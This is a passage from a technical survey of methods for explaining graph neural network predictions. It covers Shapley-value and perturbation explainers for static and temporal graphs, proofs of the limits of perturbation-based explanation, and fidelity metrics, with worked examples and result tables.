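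Suppose a graph classifier outputs 1 for a chain a–b–c if both a and c are present, whether or not b is. The Shapley values are 1/2 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c. Under the Hamiache–Navarro rule they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because the rule lets a and c cooperate only through b.

Giving b the largest score makes sense if b carries the message that lets the network combine a and c. If the network just adds up the node vectors at the end, b contributes nothing but still gets the largest score. The value therefore depends on an assumption about how the network works, which an experimenter could check by removing b.

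An exact calculation still has to cover every coalition, so on larger graphs GStarX samples small groups of nodes and averages the results.

### EdgeSHAPer and GNNShap: edges as players

EdgeSHAPer estimates a Shapley value for each bond in a molecule by sampling random coalitions and comparing the output with and without that bond. With 100 comparisons per bond, a molecule with 31 bonds needs 6,200 runs. This is manageable for a molecule, but not for a node in a dense social network, whose computation graph may have thousands of edges.

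GNNShap, like Kernel SHAP, fits one weighted regression for all the edges, so every run of the network contributes to every edge's score. The number of runs therefore depends on the precision required instead of being a fixed multiple of the number of edges, although more edges generally require more samples. GNNShap draws coalitions of all sizes, and it saves time by generating them in parallel on a graphics processor and passing them through the network in batches.

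When only the edges are players, all the nodes stay in every coalition, so for a molecule the empty coalition is a set of isolated atoms rather than an empty graph. If a classifier recognises a harmful molecule mainly from the atoms it contains, the output is already high without any bonds, and there is little credit to divide among the bonds. Low scores for every bond may therefore mean that the atoms matter more.

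### Interactions between edges

If each of two edges adds 1/2 to the output independently, both have a Shapley value of 1/2. They also have a value of 1/2 if either one is enough alone, or if the prediction needs both. The values alone can't tell these cases apart. The Shapley interaction index can, by averaging the pair test described earlier over all coalitions of the other edges:

I(a, b) = Σ_S w(S) · [ f(S + a + b) − f(S + a) − f(S + b) + f(S) ]

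with w(S) = |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The index is 0 for independent edges, −1 if either edge is enough for the prediction, and +1 if both are necessary. For two edges of the triangle it is 1/2, because their joint effect appears only when the third edge is present. Similar formulas exist for larger groups, but a graph with 31 edges already has 4,495 triples, and each index again involves exponentially many coalitions.

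GraphSHAP-IQ, which Muschalik and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes exact Shapley calculations possible for some graph classifiers. It treats nodes as the players and hides a node by replacing its features with a baseline while leaving the edges in place. In a network with L layers, each node's final vector depends only on the features of nodes within L steps. If the network adds up these vectors and applies a linear function, the output is a sum of terms that each involve only one of these neighbourhoods. Nodes that never appear together in a neighbourhood can't interact, so their joint terms are zero.

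GraphSHAP-IQ therefore only has to test combinations within each neighbourhood. For a two-layer network and an unbranched chain of 30 atoms, a neighbourhood has at most five atoms, so there are at most 30 × 2⁵ = 960 combinations to test, compared with 2³⁰, or about one billion, for the whole graph. GraphSHAP-IQ can calculate exact Shapley values and interactions for groups of any size from the network's outputs on these combinations.

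How much computation this saves depends on the shape of the graph and the design of the network. A single node with 40 neighbours has 2⁴¹ combinations in its neighbourhood, over two trillion, and extra layers enlarge every neighbourhood. The argument fails if a non-linear decoder lets distant nodes interact after the final sum. A softmax also lets them interact, so the method can explain logits exactly but not probabilities.

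### Deleting groups of edges

An approach that needs less computation is to guess which edges belong together and delete each group at once. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this with SeeExplainer in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. Their example is the nitro group, whose effect on a prediction can be much larger than the sum of the effects of its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

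SeeExplainer first divides a graph of n nodes into about √n groups around the nodes with the highest degrees. It defines a group's density as its number of edges divided by its number of nodes, and splits a group in two whenever the densities of the halves add up to more than the density of the whole. It then deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and records the drop in the output. The explanation is every group or connecting edge whose deletion has a larger effect than the average single-edge deletion. Explaining a typical molecule takes only around 40 runs.

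The splitting rule suits some chemical structures better than others. A nitro group has two bonds and three atoms, so its density is 2/3. Splitting it would leave a pair of atoms with a density of 1/2 and a single atom with a density of 0, so the rule keeps it whole. A six-atom ring has a density of 1, but its two three-atom halves have densities of 2/3 each, which add up to 4/3, so the rule cuts the ring in half.

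Chen and colleagues scored each explanation by how much the output drops when the explanation is removed, minus how much it drops when only the explanation is kept. They averaged the scores over explanations of several sizes. The table shows results for four of their ten datasets, with GIN as the network. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | SeeExplainer | Best other method | Without groups | Without connecting edges |
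|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 64.2 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 78.6 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 50.6 |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 29.0 |
| PROTEINS | 58.4 | 30.4 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

SeeExplainer had the highest score on all ten datasets, with both GIN and GCN. But it sets the size of its own explanations, whereas most of the other methods used fixed sizes. The results don't include the size of SeeExplainer's subgraphs, and a subgraph that covers most of a molecule would do well on both parts of the score. Size could also affect the last two columns, because leaving out the groups or the connecting edges makes the explanation smaller.

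The comparison includes no Shapley-based method. GraphLIME has the best results of the other methods on MUTAG and PROTEINS, but its results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe GraphLIME as perturbing nodes to explain whole graphs, but the method Huang and colleagues published selects features for single nodes and does not use perturbation.

SeeExplainer still removes only one unit at a time. If a molecule contains two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting each one separately does not change the prediction. Shapley values with the molecule's groups as players would give each nitro group 1/2, and with six groups the exact calculation takes only 64 model runs.

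### The baseline remains a choice

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide an output among the players given the output of every coalition, but not what the network should receive in place of the missing players. The table shows the exact Shapley values of the three edges into the earlier node, which averages the messages 2, 4 and 9, for three ways to remove a message. The average counts as 0 when all the edges are gone.

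| Removal | Message 2 | Message 4 | Message 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the message to 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 5 |
| Delete the edge | −0.58 | 0.92 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Replace the message with 5 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

Every row satisfies all the axioms, yet the first edge contributes positively in one row and negatively in the others. Its message of 2 raises the average compared with silence but lowers it compared with a typical message of 5. The values in the last row sum to 0 because the node still outputs 5 when every message is replaced, so there is no difference to explain.

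In the text of the GraphSVX paper, the nodes on a restored path get average features, but in the pseudocode they get the features of v, the node being explained. The two choices can lead to different scores, and a user who reads only the scores can't tell which one the software used.

In theory, SHAP averages the network's output over many possible values of a missing feature. GraphSVX instead runs the network once on the feature's average value, which Duval and Malliaros justify by assuming that the network is linear and the features are independent. If the network is nonlinear, the two results can differ. For example, if a feature is equally often −1 and 1, and the network leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the average output is 0.5, but the output for the average feature is 0. Drawing many real values would avoid this error but would require more runs for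 every coalition.

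## Graphs whose edges carry times

The graphs discussed so far show only whether an edge exists, but many edges also occur at a particular time, as when a customer buys a product at 14:05. Two colleagues may exchange hundreds of emails, each a separate edge between the same two nodes. An edge with a time stamp is called an event, and a GNN that predicts from events is called a temporal GNN. It might predict whether two people will be in contact at a given moment. An experimenter can still remove one event and measure how the prediction changes, but the removal also affects the timing of the remaining events.

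### Snapshots, event streams and two kinds of model

*GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) describes two ways to store graphs whose edges carry times. A snapshot graph is a series of ordinary graphs, such as one per day. An event graph is a stream of individual events in time order.

Snapshots lose detail. If two people exchange messages at 9:00, 9:05 and 17:00, a daily snapshot contains just one edge between them. Sussek and Heindorf (2026) note in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* that the accuracy of snapshot models depends heavily on the snapshot interval. Snapshots still suit some data well, such as traffic speeds reported every 15 minutes on a fixed road network. A typical snapshot model runs a GNN on each snapshot and passes a hidden state, which summarizes the past, to the next.

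Most explainers for event streams target two designs. The Temporal Graph Attention Network (TGAT) computes a node's vector by looking back at the node's earlier events. Each event contributes a message that depends on the other node, the event's features and the time that has passed since, and attention weights determine how much each message counts. A second layer does the same for the other nodes, using only events that happened earlier still. TGAT works with elapsed times rather than dates. Temporal models usually encode an elapsed time Δt as a set of waves with learned frequencies w₁ to w_d:

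T(Δt) = √(1/d) · [ cos(w₁Δt), sin(w₁Δt), …, cos(w_dΔt), sin(w_dΔt) ]

The Temporal Graph Network (TGN) also gives every node a memory, a vector that summarises the node's history. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, set out its computation in four steps:

1. **Message.** When two nodes have an event, TGN computes a message for each from both memories, the event's features and the elapsed time.
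2. **Aggregation.** TGN processes events in batches. If a node receives several messages in one batch, TGN averages them or keeps the latest.
3. **Update.** A recurrent unit merges the message with the node's old memory to produce the new one.
4. **Embedding.** When a prediction is due, TGN combines the node's memory with the memories and features from its most recent events, using attention or a sum.

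Only the last step resembles an ordinary GNN layer. The first three process the whole history of events, so a node's memory can depend on much earlier events between nodes it has never interacted with.

### What changes when an event disappears

Suppose a node has events at times 2, 5 and 9, and the network makes a prediction about it at time 10. Deleting the event at time 9 increases the time since the node's last event from 1 unit to 5. The prediction may then change because the network lost the content of the deleted event, or because the node now looks inactive.

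In TGAT, as in an ordinary GAT, deleting an event raises the attention weights of the remaining events. Many models also use only a node's n most recent events. If a node has events at times 2, 5 and 9 and n = 2, the model uses the events at 5 and 9. If the event at 9 is deleted before this selection, the model uses the events at 2 and 5 instead, so the deletion also adds new information.

In TGN, the effects of deleting the event at time 5 spread further. The node has a different memory at its event at time 9, and the recorded gap since its previous event grows from 4 to 7. The other node in that event also receives a different message, which affects its own later events.

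Sussek and Heindorf avoid some of these side effects by replacing an absent event with an average event:

ē = (u, v, t_v − t̄, x̄)

The replacement event joins the same two nodes, u and v. Its features x̄ are the averages over all events, and its time is t_v − t̄, where t_v is usually the time of the prediction and t̄ is the average gap between consecutive events. The connection stays in place, so no part of the graph gets cut off. The features of the event's source node are also set to zero, to test whether the event matters only because it passes on information from further away.

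In the example, the gaps between the three events are 3 and 4. If these are typical of the data, t̄ is 3.5 and the average event happens at time 6.5.

| Change | Times of the events | Time since the last event | Gaps between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 9 | 1 | 3, 4 |
| Delete the event at 9 | 2, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Delete the event at 5 | 2, 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Replace the event at 9 | 2, 5, 6.5 | 3.5 | 3, 1.5 |
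| Replace the event at 2 | 5, 6.5, 9 | 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |

Replacing the last event with the average event moves it back in time, a milder change than deleting it. But replacing the event at time 2 moves it forward, so an old contact that is supposed to be absent looks recent. The average event also keeps the evidence that the two nodes were in contact. If a network relies mainly on which nodes have been in contact, replacement may have almost no effect on its output.

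### Searching for a set of events: T-GNNExplainer

*Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Xia et al., 2023) presents T-GNNExplainer, which looks for a small set of past events that accounts for a prediction. Like SubgraphX, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it scores a set by how well the set preserves the prediction instead of by a Shapley value.

According to Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), the search starts from the 25 most recent events in the neighbourhood and removes them one at a time until the set is small enough. There are about 3.3 million ways to keep 10 of 25 events, and the search makes 500 passes by default. A small network called the navigator, trained in advance, predicts which events are important and guides the search.

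Xia and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 50% in the area under the curve of fidelity against explanation size. A later reproduction, *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, confirmed the main findings. But the restriction to a few candidates is a serious weakness, because an event outside the starting set can't appear in the explanation, no matter how much it matters.

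### Recurring patterns: TempME

A search over single events can return unrelated ones, such as a message from last week and a purchase from last year. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) therefore builds explanations from temporal motifs, small patterns of events that recur in a particular order. For example, if A contacts B and then B contacts C, A and C may be in contact next.

TempME collects motifs by starting at one of the two nodes in question and stepping back in time. At each step it picks a random earlier event that touches a node already in the motif, and it usually stops at three events and three nodes. A small GNN turns each motif into a vector, and another small network gives the motif an importance score between 0 and 1. The explanation is all the events in the selected motifs. Like PGExplainer, TempME is trained on many predictions at once, so explaining a new one is fast.

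The training loss rewards motifs that preserve the prediction and charges for the information they contain. To set this charge, Chen and Ying shuffle the order of all the events and count how often each type of motif occurs in the shuffled graph. Rearranged slightly, the charge is

(1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] + s log(s/p) + s · Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here s is the average importance score and p is the share of motifs that the user expects to matter. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the important motifs and mᵢ of the motifs in the shuffled graph. The first two terms are zero when s equals p, and the sum is zero when the important motifs have the same mix of types as the shuffled graph. If two types are equally common after shuffling, the sum is 0 for a 50–50 mix of important motifs and 0.37 for a 90–10 mix. The explainer will produce the uneven mix only if it helps to preserve the prediction.

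The next table shows the percentage of explanations that leave the predicted label unchanged. The percentages are averages over explanations that contain up to 30% of the events. UCI is a social network, and US Legis is a political one.

| Model and dataset | Random events | T-GNNExplainer | TempME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT, Wikipedia | 70.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| TGAT, UCI | 54.5 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| TGAT, US Legis | 54.2 | 90.4 | 96.1 |
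| TGN, Wikipedia | 91.9 | 93.5 | 95.8 |
| TGN, UCI | 87.2 | 94.2 | 96.3 |
| TGN, US Legis | 72.3 | 90.4 | 94.4 |

TempME usually performs better, though its lead on Wikipedia with TGAT is too small to be meaningful. It is also much faster in that setting, taking 0.13 seconds per explanation compared with 27 seconds for T-GNNExplainer. TempME's time excludes preparation, which Sussek and Heindorf say takes several hours.

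Chen and Ying also show that TempME's explanations are more cohesive, with events closer together in the graph and in time. This follows almost directly from building the explanations out of connected motifs. Cohesion makes them easier to read, but a network may well rely on scattered events, in which case a cohesive explanation would be wrong. Later researchers have had trouble checking TempME's results. Sussek and Heindorf found the public code incomplete and had to reconstruct part of it, and Xiong and colleagues left TempME out of their comparison for similar reasons.

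### Shapley values for events

Sussek and Heindorf published two explainers in April 2026. One of them, Event Explainer, applies Kernel SHAP with the events as players and the average event as the baseline value. It gives each event a positive or negative score, whereas T-GNNExplainer returns only a set of events and TempME only importance scores. Event Explainer doesn't need a second network or access to the model's internals.

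Their Feature Explainer splits an event's score among its features, its timing and the node it comes from. Each event in the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets has 172 features, and therefore 174 parts in all. Treating every part of every event as a separate player would take far too many runs, and the results wouldn't match the event scores. Suppose the output is 1 only if event A has both its timing and its feature, and event B is present.

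| | A's timing | A's feature | A in total | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events as players | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every part as a player | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When every part is a player, A gets more credit than B simply because it has more parts. Owen values, another rule from game theory, prevent this by considering only orders in which the parts of each event join one directly after another. In the example, A's parts matter only when B has joined before them, which happens in half of these orders, and the two parts then share the credit. For n events with p parts each, the Owen value of part f is

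Ω_f = Σ_H Σ_S w(H) · w(S) · [ val(H + S + f) − val(H + S) ]

with w(H) = |H|! (n − |H| − 1)! / n! and w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

H runs over sets of other complete events, and S over sets of other parts of the same event. The function val gives the network's output on a coalition, relative to its output when every event is replaced by its average. The Owen values of an event's parts add up to the Shapley value of the event.

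To estimate them, the explainer draws k random sets of other events and l random sets of the event's own parts, then runs the network on every combination. This requires about k × l runs instead of an exponential number, but it still takes around 50 seconds per event, compared with 1.8 seconds for a whole prediction with the Event Explainer.

### Results under both kinds of removal

Sussek and Heindorf tested each explainer by keeping only the events it ranked highest and either removing the others or replacing them with average events. The table shows how far this moved the predicted probability from the original, averaged over all explanation sizes. Each cell gives the result for removal, then for replacement, and lower is better. The MOOC dataset records students' visits to the pages of an online course.

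| Dataset and model | T-GNNExplainer | TempME | Event Explainer | Feature Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOC, TGAT | 0.317 / 0.238 | 0.079 / 0.119 | 0.067 / 0.097 | 0.067 / 0.077 |
| MOOC, TGN | 0.210 / 0.283 | 0.140 / 0.251 | 0.074 / 0.115 | 0.049 / 0.085 |
| Wikipedia, TGAT | 0.130 / 0.086 | 0.056 / 0.041 | 0.048 / 0.027 | 0.045 / 0.028 |
| Reddit, TGAT | 0.227 / 0.171 | 0.082 / 0.062 | 0.084 / 0.059 | 0.082 / 0.057 |

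The Shapley explainers do best or nearly best under both removal and replacement. They compute their scores with replacement, which might have given them an advantage only in the replacement test, so it's reassuring that they also do well under removal. Their lead over TempME is clear on MOOC, modest on Wikipedia and negligible on Reddit.

The gap to T-GNNExplainer is harder to interpret. The version that Sussek and Heindorf ran could remove only 20 randomly chosen events, so its smallest explanations still contained about 80% of the events, and it produced none at smaller sizes. The Feature Explainer can keep the useful part of an event and drop the rest, which makes small explanations easier to produce.

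The ranking also depends on the measure. When the test compares the new prediction with the true answer instead of the original prediction, T-GNNExplainer comes first on Wikipedia under both operations.

The meaning of "removal" here is not entirely clear. The text describes excluding events, which can disconnect the graph, while the caption of the results table describes them as "zeroed out". In TGAT the two may have much the same effect, because the software fills unused places with events made of zeros.

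### The time-stamp fault

Sussek and Heindorf found that a two-layer TGAT accurately predicted event times, even on new graphs, in an artificial dataset on which it should have failed. The dataset has 50 time stamps with 1,000 small graphs for each, and all the features are zero. The task is to predict the time t at which nodes A and B interact. Their neighbours' events always occur exactly one step earlier, and those of the neighbours' neighbours one step before that, so every elapsed time is 1 and nothing indicates t.

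The Event Explainer gave a high score to an event between B and a node H, even though that event looks the same in every graph. The Feature Explainer then assigned most of that score to H's features, which are all zero. The network must therefore have been getting some other information through H, which is unusual only in having no earlier events.

Sussek and Heindorf found the cause in the code. When a node has too few earlier events, the software fills the empty places with fake events whose features and time stamps are zero, and gives them very low attention scores. This works as long as there is at least one real event. If every place is empty, all the scores are equally low, and the softmax turns them into equal weights, such as 1/3 each for three empty places. The network then computes the elapsed time between H's event at t − 1 and the fake events at time 0, which reveals the date.

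This is one of the more convincing successes for an explainer, because it revealed a specific error that anyone can check in the code. It also shows how deletion can mislead, since very small explanations leave many nodes without earlier events, and the network then reads dates from events that don't exist. Sussek and Heindorf blame this for a sudden drop in fidelity that all the explainers show at small sizes. The drop disappears when average events replace the deleted ones, and it doesn't occur in one-layer models. Both results fit their account.

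### Events that survive in the memory

Suppose a meets b at time 2, b meets c at time 5, and c meets d at time 9. A TGN with one embedding layer then makes a prediction about d at time 10. That layer can reach only the last event. But c's memory contains information from b's memory, which contains information from a's, so all three events can affect the prediction.

In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues criticised T-GNNExplainer and TempME for ignoring this. Both explainers perturb the events that enter the embedding step but leave the memories unchanged, so the memories still contain information from the "removed" events. This may be why random events did so well in Chen and Ying's tests on TGN. On UCI, a random selection of at most 30% of the events preserved the label 87% of the time with TGN, but only 55% with TGAT, which has no memory.

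The Shapley explainers may have the same problem. Sussek and Heindorf treat a prediction as a function of the events within a few steps of the node and state that events further away do not affect it, which is true of TGAT but not of TGN.

Xiong and colleagues tested the criticism on two simulations where they knew the right answer:

- **Infections.** A disease spreads among 500 people, with 20 contacts per time step. A contact passes on the infection with a probability of 0.1 if both people wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. The network predicts who is infected, and the correct explanation is a chain of contacts that leads back to one of the first five cases.
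- **Attackers.** A social network contains groups of five users in the shape of a house. A group counts as an attack if all six of its links appeared within seven time steps, and the network predicts whether the graph contains an attack.

The paper's own method, Event Relevance (ER), is a decomposition method. It traces the output back through the messages that updated the memories, without perturbing anything. The paper compares ER with occluding one event at a time and with a version of T-GNNExplainer that also perturbs the memories. The infection column shows how well the top-ranked events covered a complete chain.

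| Method | Infection chains found | Attackers, precision | Attackers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| ER, embedding step only | 0.10 | – | – |
| Event occlusion | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| T-GNNExplainer with memories | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The first two rows contain the best evidence for the criticism. ER loses nearly all its accuracy on infections when it ignores the memory and nothing else about the method changes. The evidence against T-GNNExplainer is less direct. The original version scored 0.06 on the infection chains, and the version that could perturb the memories scored slightly worse, so ignoring the memory can't be the method's only problem.

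Occlusion does much better than T-GNNExplainer, and it makes the same kind of errors as on ordinary graphs. It found the attackers about as well as ER when a graph contained only one group of them, but tended to miss them when there were several groups and any one was enough to produce the model's prediction.

On large graphs, occlusion also takes too long. ICEWS18 is a record of 468,558 political events from 2018, such as one country threatening another. Running the network on it once takes about a minute, so removing every event in turn would take 325 days, whereas ER took 20 minutes. On this dataset, ER did best when the test removed the top-ranked events, but a simple gradient method did slightly better when the test kept only those events.

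In one example from ICEWS18, the network correctly predicted that the United Nations would make an appeal to Poland's legislature on 22 March 2018. ER selected protests by Polish citizens against the legislature more than two months earlier, and an accusation from the European Commission. T-GNNExplainer selected only events from the previous two days, mostly about the United Nations and unrelated to Poland. It could not have selected the protests, because it starts from the 25 most recent events. Nobody knows which events the network used.

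### Tracing a memory back to its events

Liu and colleagues independently made the same criticism and presented their method, MemExplainer, in July 2026. It also divides up the output instead of perturbing the input. It first splits the output among the recent events and the memories that the embedding step used, then traces each memory back in time.

Suppose node 3 interacted with node 1 at time 1 and node 2 at time 3. MemExplainer divides the credit for node 3's current memory among the event at time 3, the memory that node 3 had before it, and the memory that node 2 had before it. It then traces node 3's older memory back to the event at time 1, and node 2's memory back to the events that formed it. At each step, each part's share is proportional to its contribution. If two parts add 3 and 1 to a value that has 2 units of credit, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. If the tracing goes back far enough,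 the scores of all the events add up to the logit.

Each step back leads to two older memories, so the number of branches can double with each step and reach 1,024 after ten. The experiments used five steps. Even with ten, an explanation took at most six seconds, but shallower searches gave better explanations on the Enron emails and on UCI.

Across nine datasets, MemExplainer preserved the original predictions better than T-GNNExplainer, TempME, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The difference from the runner-up was statistically significant in about three quarters of cases. But the comparison leaves out event occlusion, which was the strongest competing method in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

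The scores also don't measure what would happen if an event were absent. Gates in the recurrent unit control how much of the old memory is kept, and MemExplainer treats these gates as fixed weights. If an event matters because it makes the network forget earlier ones, its score doesn't include that effect. Removing the event and recomputing all the later memories would capture it, but would take much more computation.

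### Explainers for snapshots

Snapshot models pose a similar problem because their hidden state carries information forward from earlier snapshots. *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (He, Vu and colleagues, 2022) explains traffic forecasts for 156 roads in Shenzhen by applying PGM-Explainer to one snapshot at a time. The method perturbs the roads' current speeds but keeps the hidden state computed from the original data. The result shows which roads' current speeds matter given that hidden state, but it can't show that a traffic jam an hour ago caused the forecast.

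The method then looks for a pattern of dependence between roads that fits many consecutive snapshots, and keeps the pattern with the longest time window. The user therefore does not have to read 96 separate explanations for a single day.

GRExplainer, by Li and colleagues, handles both snapshots and event streams. It orders the nodes around a prediction by distance from a starting node for snapshots and by time for events. A recurrent network then processes this sequence and selects which earlier nodes each node should connect to, and the selected edges form the explanation. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of nodes, which is usually far smaller than the number of edges.

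For snapshots, Li and colleagues compared the method with GNNExplainer, run separately on each snapshot. The table shows the largest drop in the prediction after removing the explanation, and the average drop over explanations of different sizes. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Best drop, GNNExplainer | Best drop, GRExplainer | Average, GNNExplainer | Average, GRExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
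| Reddit-Binary | −0.072 | 0.068 | −0.063 | −0.025 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.624 | 0.620 | 0.148 | 0.159 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.488 | 0.558 |

These are small gains over a method that does not use time information. Each graph also had only three to six snapshots.

For event streams, Li and colleagues report an improvement of 35,440% on MOOC with TGN, but the best earlier score was only 0.005, so almost any increase would be a large percentage. They describe the score as a change in probability, which can't exceed 1, yet the new score is 1.777. They also say that the training loss keeps the predictions on the explanation close to those on the full graph, but the printed formula rewards a large difference between them. I would not rely on the event results until someone explains these discrepancies.

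### Networks that no perturbation can tell apart

Vu and Thai (2023) prove in *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* that a network's responses to perturbation don't always contain enough information to explain how it works. For each type of perturbation, they construct two networks that work differently inside but respond identically. An explainer that uses only the responses must give both networks the same explanation, which is wrong for at least one of them.

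Their networks are of the snapshot kind. The graph stays the same, and each node receives a new number at every time step.

The proof for node perturbations uses a square in which node 1 is joined to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Node 1 has to output the largest positive number that node 3 has received so far. The two nodes aren't neighbours, so the signal needs two layers and must pass through node 2 or node 4. A node j that holds the signal hⱼ sends

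max(0, hⱼ − sⱼ)

where sⱼ is a fixed number. If sⱼ is 0, the node passes on its whole signal. If sⱼ is a large number K, the node stays silent as long as its signal is no larger than K. In one network, nodes 2 and 3 send and nodes 1 and 4 are silent. In the other, nodes 3 and 4 send and nodes 1 and 2 are silent.

Suppose K is 100 and node 3 receives a 5. In the first layer of both networks, node 3 sends 5 to nodes 2 and 4. In the second layer of the first network, node 2 sends 5 − 0 = 5 to node 1, while node 4 sends nothing because 5 − 100 is negative. In the other network, node 4 sends the 5 and node 2 sends nothing. Either way, node 1 receives 5 and keeps the larger of 5 and the largest earlier value.

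| Perturbation at the first time step | Output, route through node 2 | Output, route through node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Set node 3's input to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set node 2's input to 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Set node 4's input to 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete the edge between 2 and 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete the edge between 3 and 4 | 5 | 0 |

Node 2's own input has no effect, even when the signal passes through node 2, because that input reaches node 1 in the first layer and the second layer overwrites it. Changing the nodes' inputs therefore can't reveal the signal's route, and an explainer that only changes inputs has to treat nodes 2 and 4 alike. Deleting a single edge is enough to reveal the route.

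Vu and Thai found the same pattern with GNNExplainer on a ring of six nodes, where a signal had to travel two steps. When GNNExplainer perturbed only nodes, it selected every edge on the signal's route but also half of the other edges. When it perturbed both nodes and edges, it selected only half of the edges on the route. A simple ranking of edges by their effect on the prediction identified the correct edges every time.

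Deleting edges can also fail to show whether a node takes part in a prediction. Suppose that in a chain 1–2–3, node 1 has to output the larger of the inputs to nodes 2 and 3. One network does this, but in a second network node 3 sends nothing, so the output depends only on node 2. If node 2 receives 7 and node 3 receives 4, both networks output 7. Both still output 7 without the edge between 2 and 3, and both output 0 without the edge between 1 and 2. Raising node 3's input to 9 would distinguish them, because only the first network would then output 9. Node 3's original input of 4 doesn't change the prediction, since it is smaller than 7, but Vu and Thai still count node 3 as contributing because the first network compared the two numbers.

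Combined perturbations can fail to show where a network stores past inputs. In the same chain, suppose node 1 now has to output the largest input that node 3 has ever received. In one network, node 3 sends its current input and node 1 stores the largest value so far. In the other, node 3 stores the largest value and sends it each time. If node 3 receives 8 and then 3, node 1 outputs 8 in both networks. Changing the inputs changes both outputs equally, and deleting either edge reduces both to 0, so no combination of the two reveals which node stores the largest value.

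### What the proofs assume

The theorems for node perturbations, combined perturbations and edge deletion all require inputs no larger than K, and the one for edge deletion also keeps the inputs fixed. If K were 100, a signal of 130 would make a silent node pass on 30, and the networks would no longer work as described. Vu and Thai argue that the limit is a mild restriction because training can make K arbitrarily large, and because explainers such as LIME give little weight to large changes.

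The explainer must also have no access to the network's internals, because anyone who could read the values sⱼ would immediately see which nodes are silent. The theorems establish only that for every K and every explainer there is some network on which the explainer fails. They don't show how common such networks are.

To show that the problem isn't confined to hand-made examples, Vu and Thai built pairs of networks from trained layers for traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles. The two networks in each pair gave identical forecasts but stored the past in different ways. Vu and Thai deliberately combined the layers to make the outputs match, so we can't infer from these pairs how often ordinary training produces one.

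How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a road planner wants to know how a forecast would change with the traffic on one street, the answer is the same for both networks in a pair, and a perturbation method can report it correctly. That answer is not enough for a developer who wants to know which part of the network stores information about the past.

The results for node perturbations and for edge deletion also apply to ordinary GNNs without a time dimension. The combined result also assumes that deleting an edge removes it at every time step. If the chain is cut only at the second step, the network with its memory at node 1 still outputs 8, while the one with its memory at node 3 outputs 0. Vu and Thai suggest using perturbations of this kind. Removing a single event from an event stream has a similar effect, because earlier contacts between the same two nodes remain.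 The combined proof therefore doesn't apply directly to explainers that remove single events and recompute the memories.

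## Scoring explanations when the right answer is unknown

For most predictions, nobody knows which edges the network used. Researchers therefore usually score an explanation by how much the output changes when they delete the edges it selects (deletion fidelity) or keep only those edges (retention fidelity). Both tests are perturbations, so they share many weaknesses with the explainers they evaluate.

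### Deletion fidelity, retention fidelity and sparsity

Let E be the explanation, G∖E the graph without it, and p the network's probability for the class in question. The three standard measures are

Fid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G∖E) ]

Fid− = average of [ p(G) − p(E) ]

sparsity = average of [ 1 − |E| / |G| ]

where |E| and |G| are numbers of edges and the averages run over all the graphs in the test. A good explanation has a high deletion fidelity (Fid+), a retention fidelity (Fid−) near zero, and a high sparsity.

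The label form records only whether the network predicts class y. If 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, then

Fid+ = average of ( 1[f(G) = y] − 1[f(G∖E) = y] )

Fid− = average of ( 1[f(G) = y] − 1[f(E) = y] )

For example, take two molecules with 30 bonds each and a network with two classes:

| | Molecule A | Molecule B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, whole molecule | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
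| Probability without the explanation | 0.35 | 0.60 | |
| Probability with only the explanation | 0.80 | 0.45 | |
| Bonds in the explanation | 6 | 3 | |
| Fid+, probability form | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Fid+, label form | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fid−, probability form | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Fid−, label form | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sparsity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the label form, B's explanation fails both tests completely, although deleting it lowered the probability by a third.

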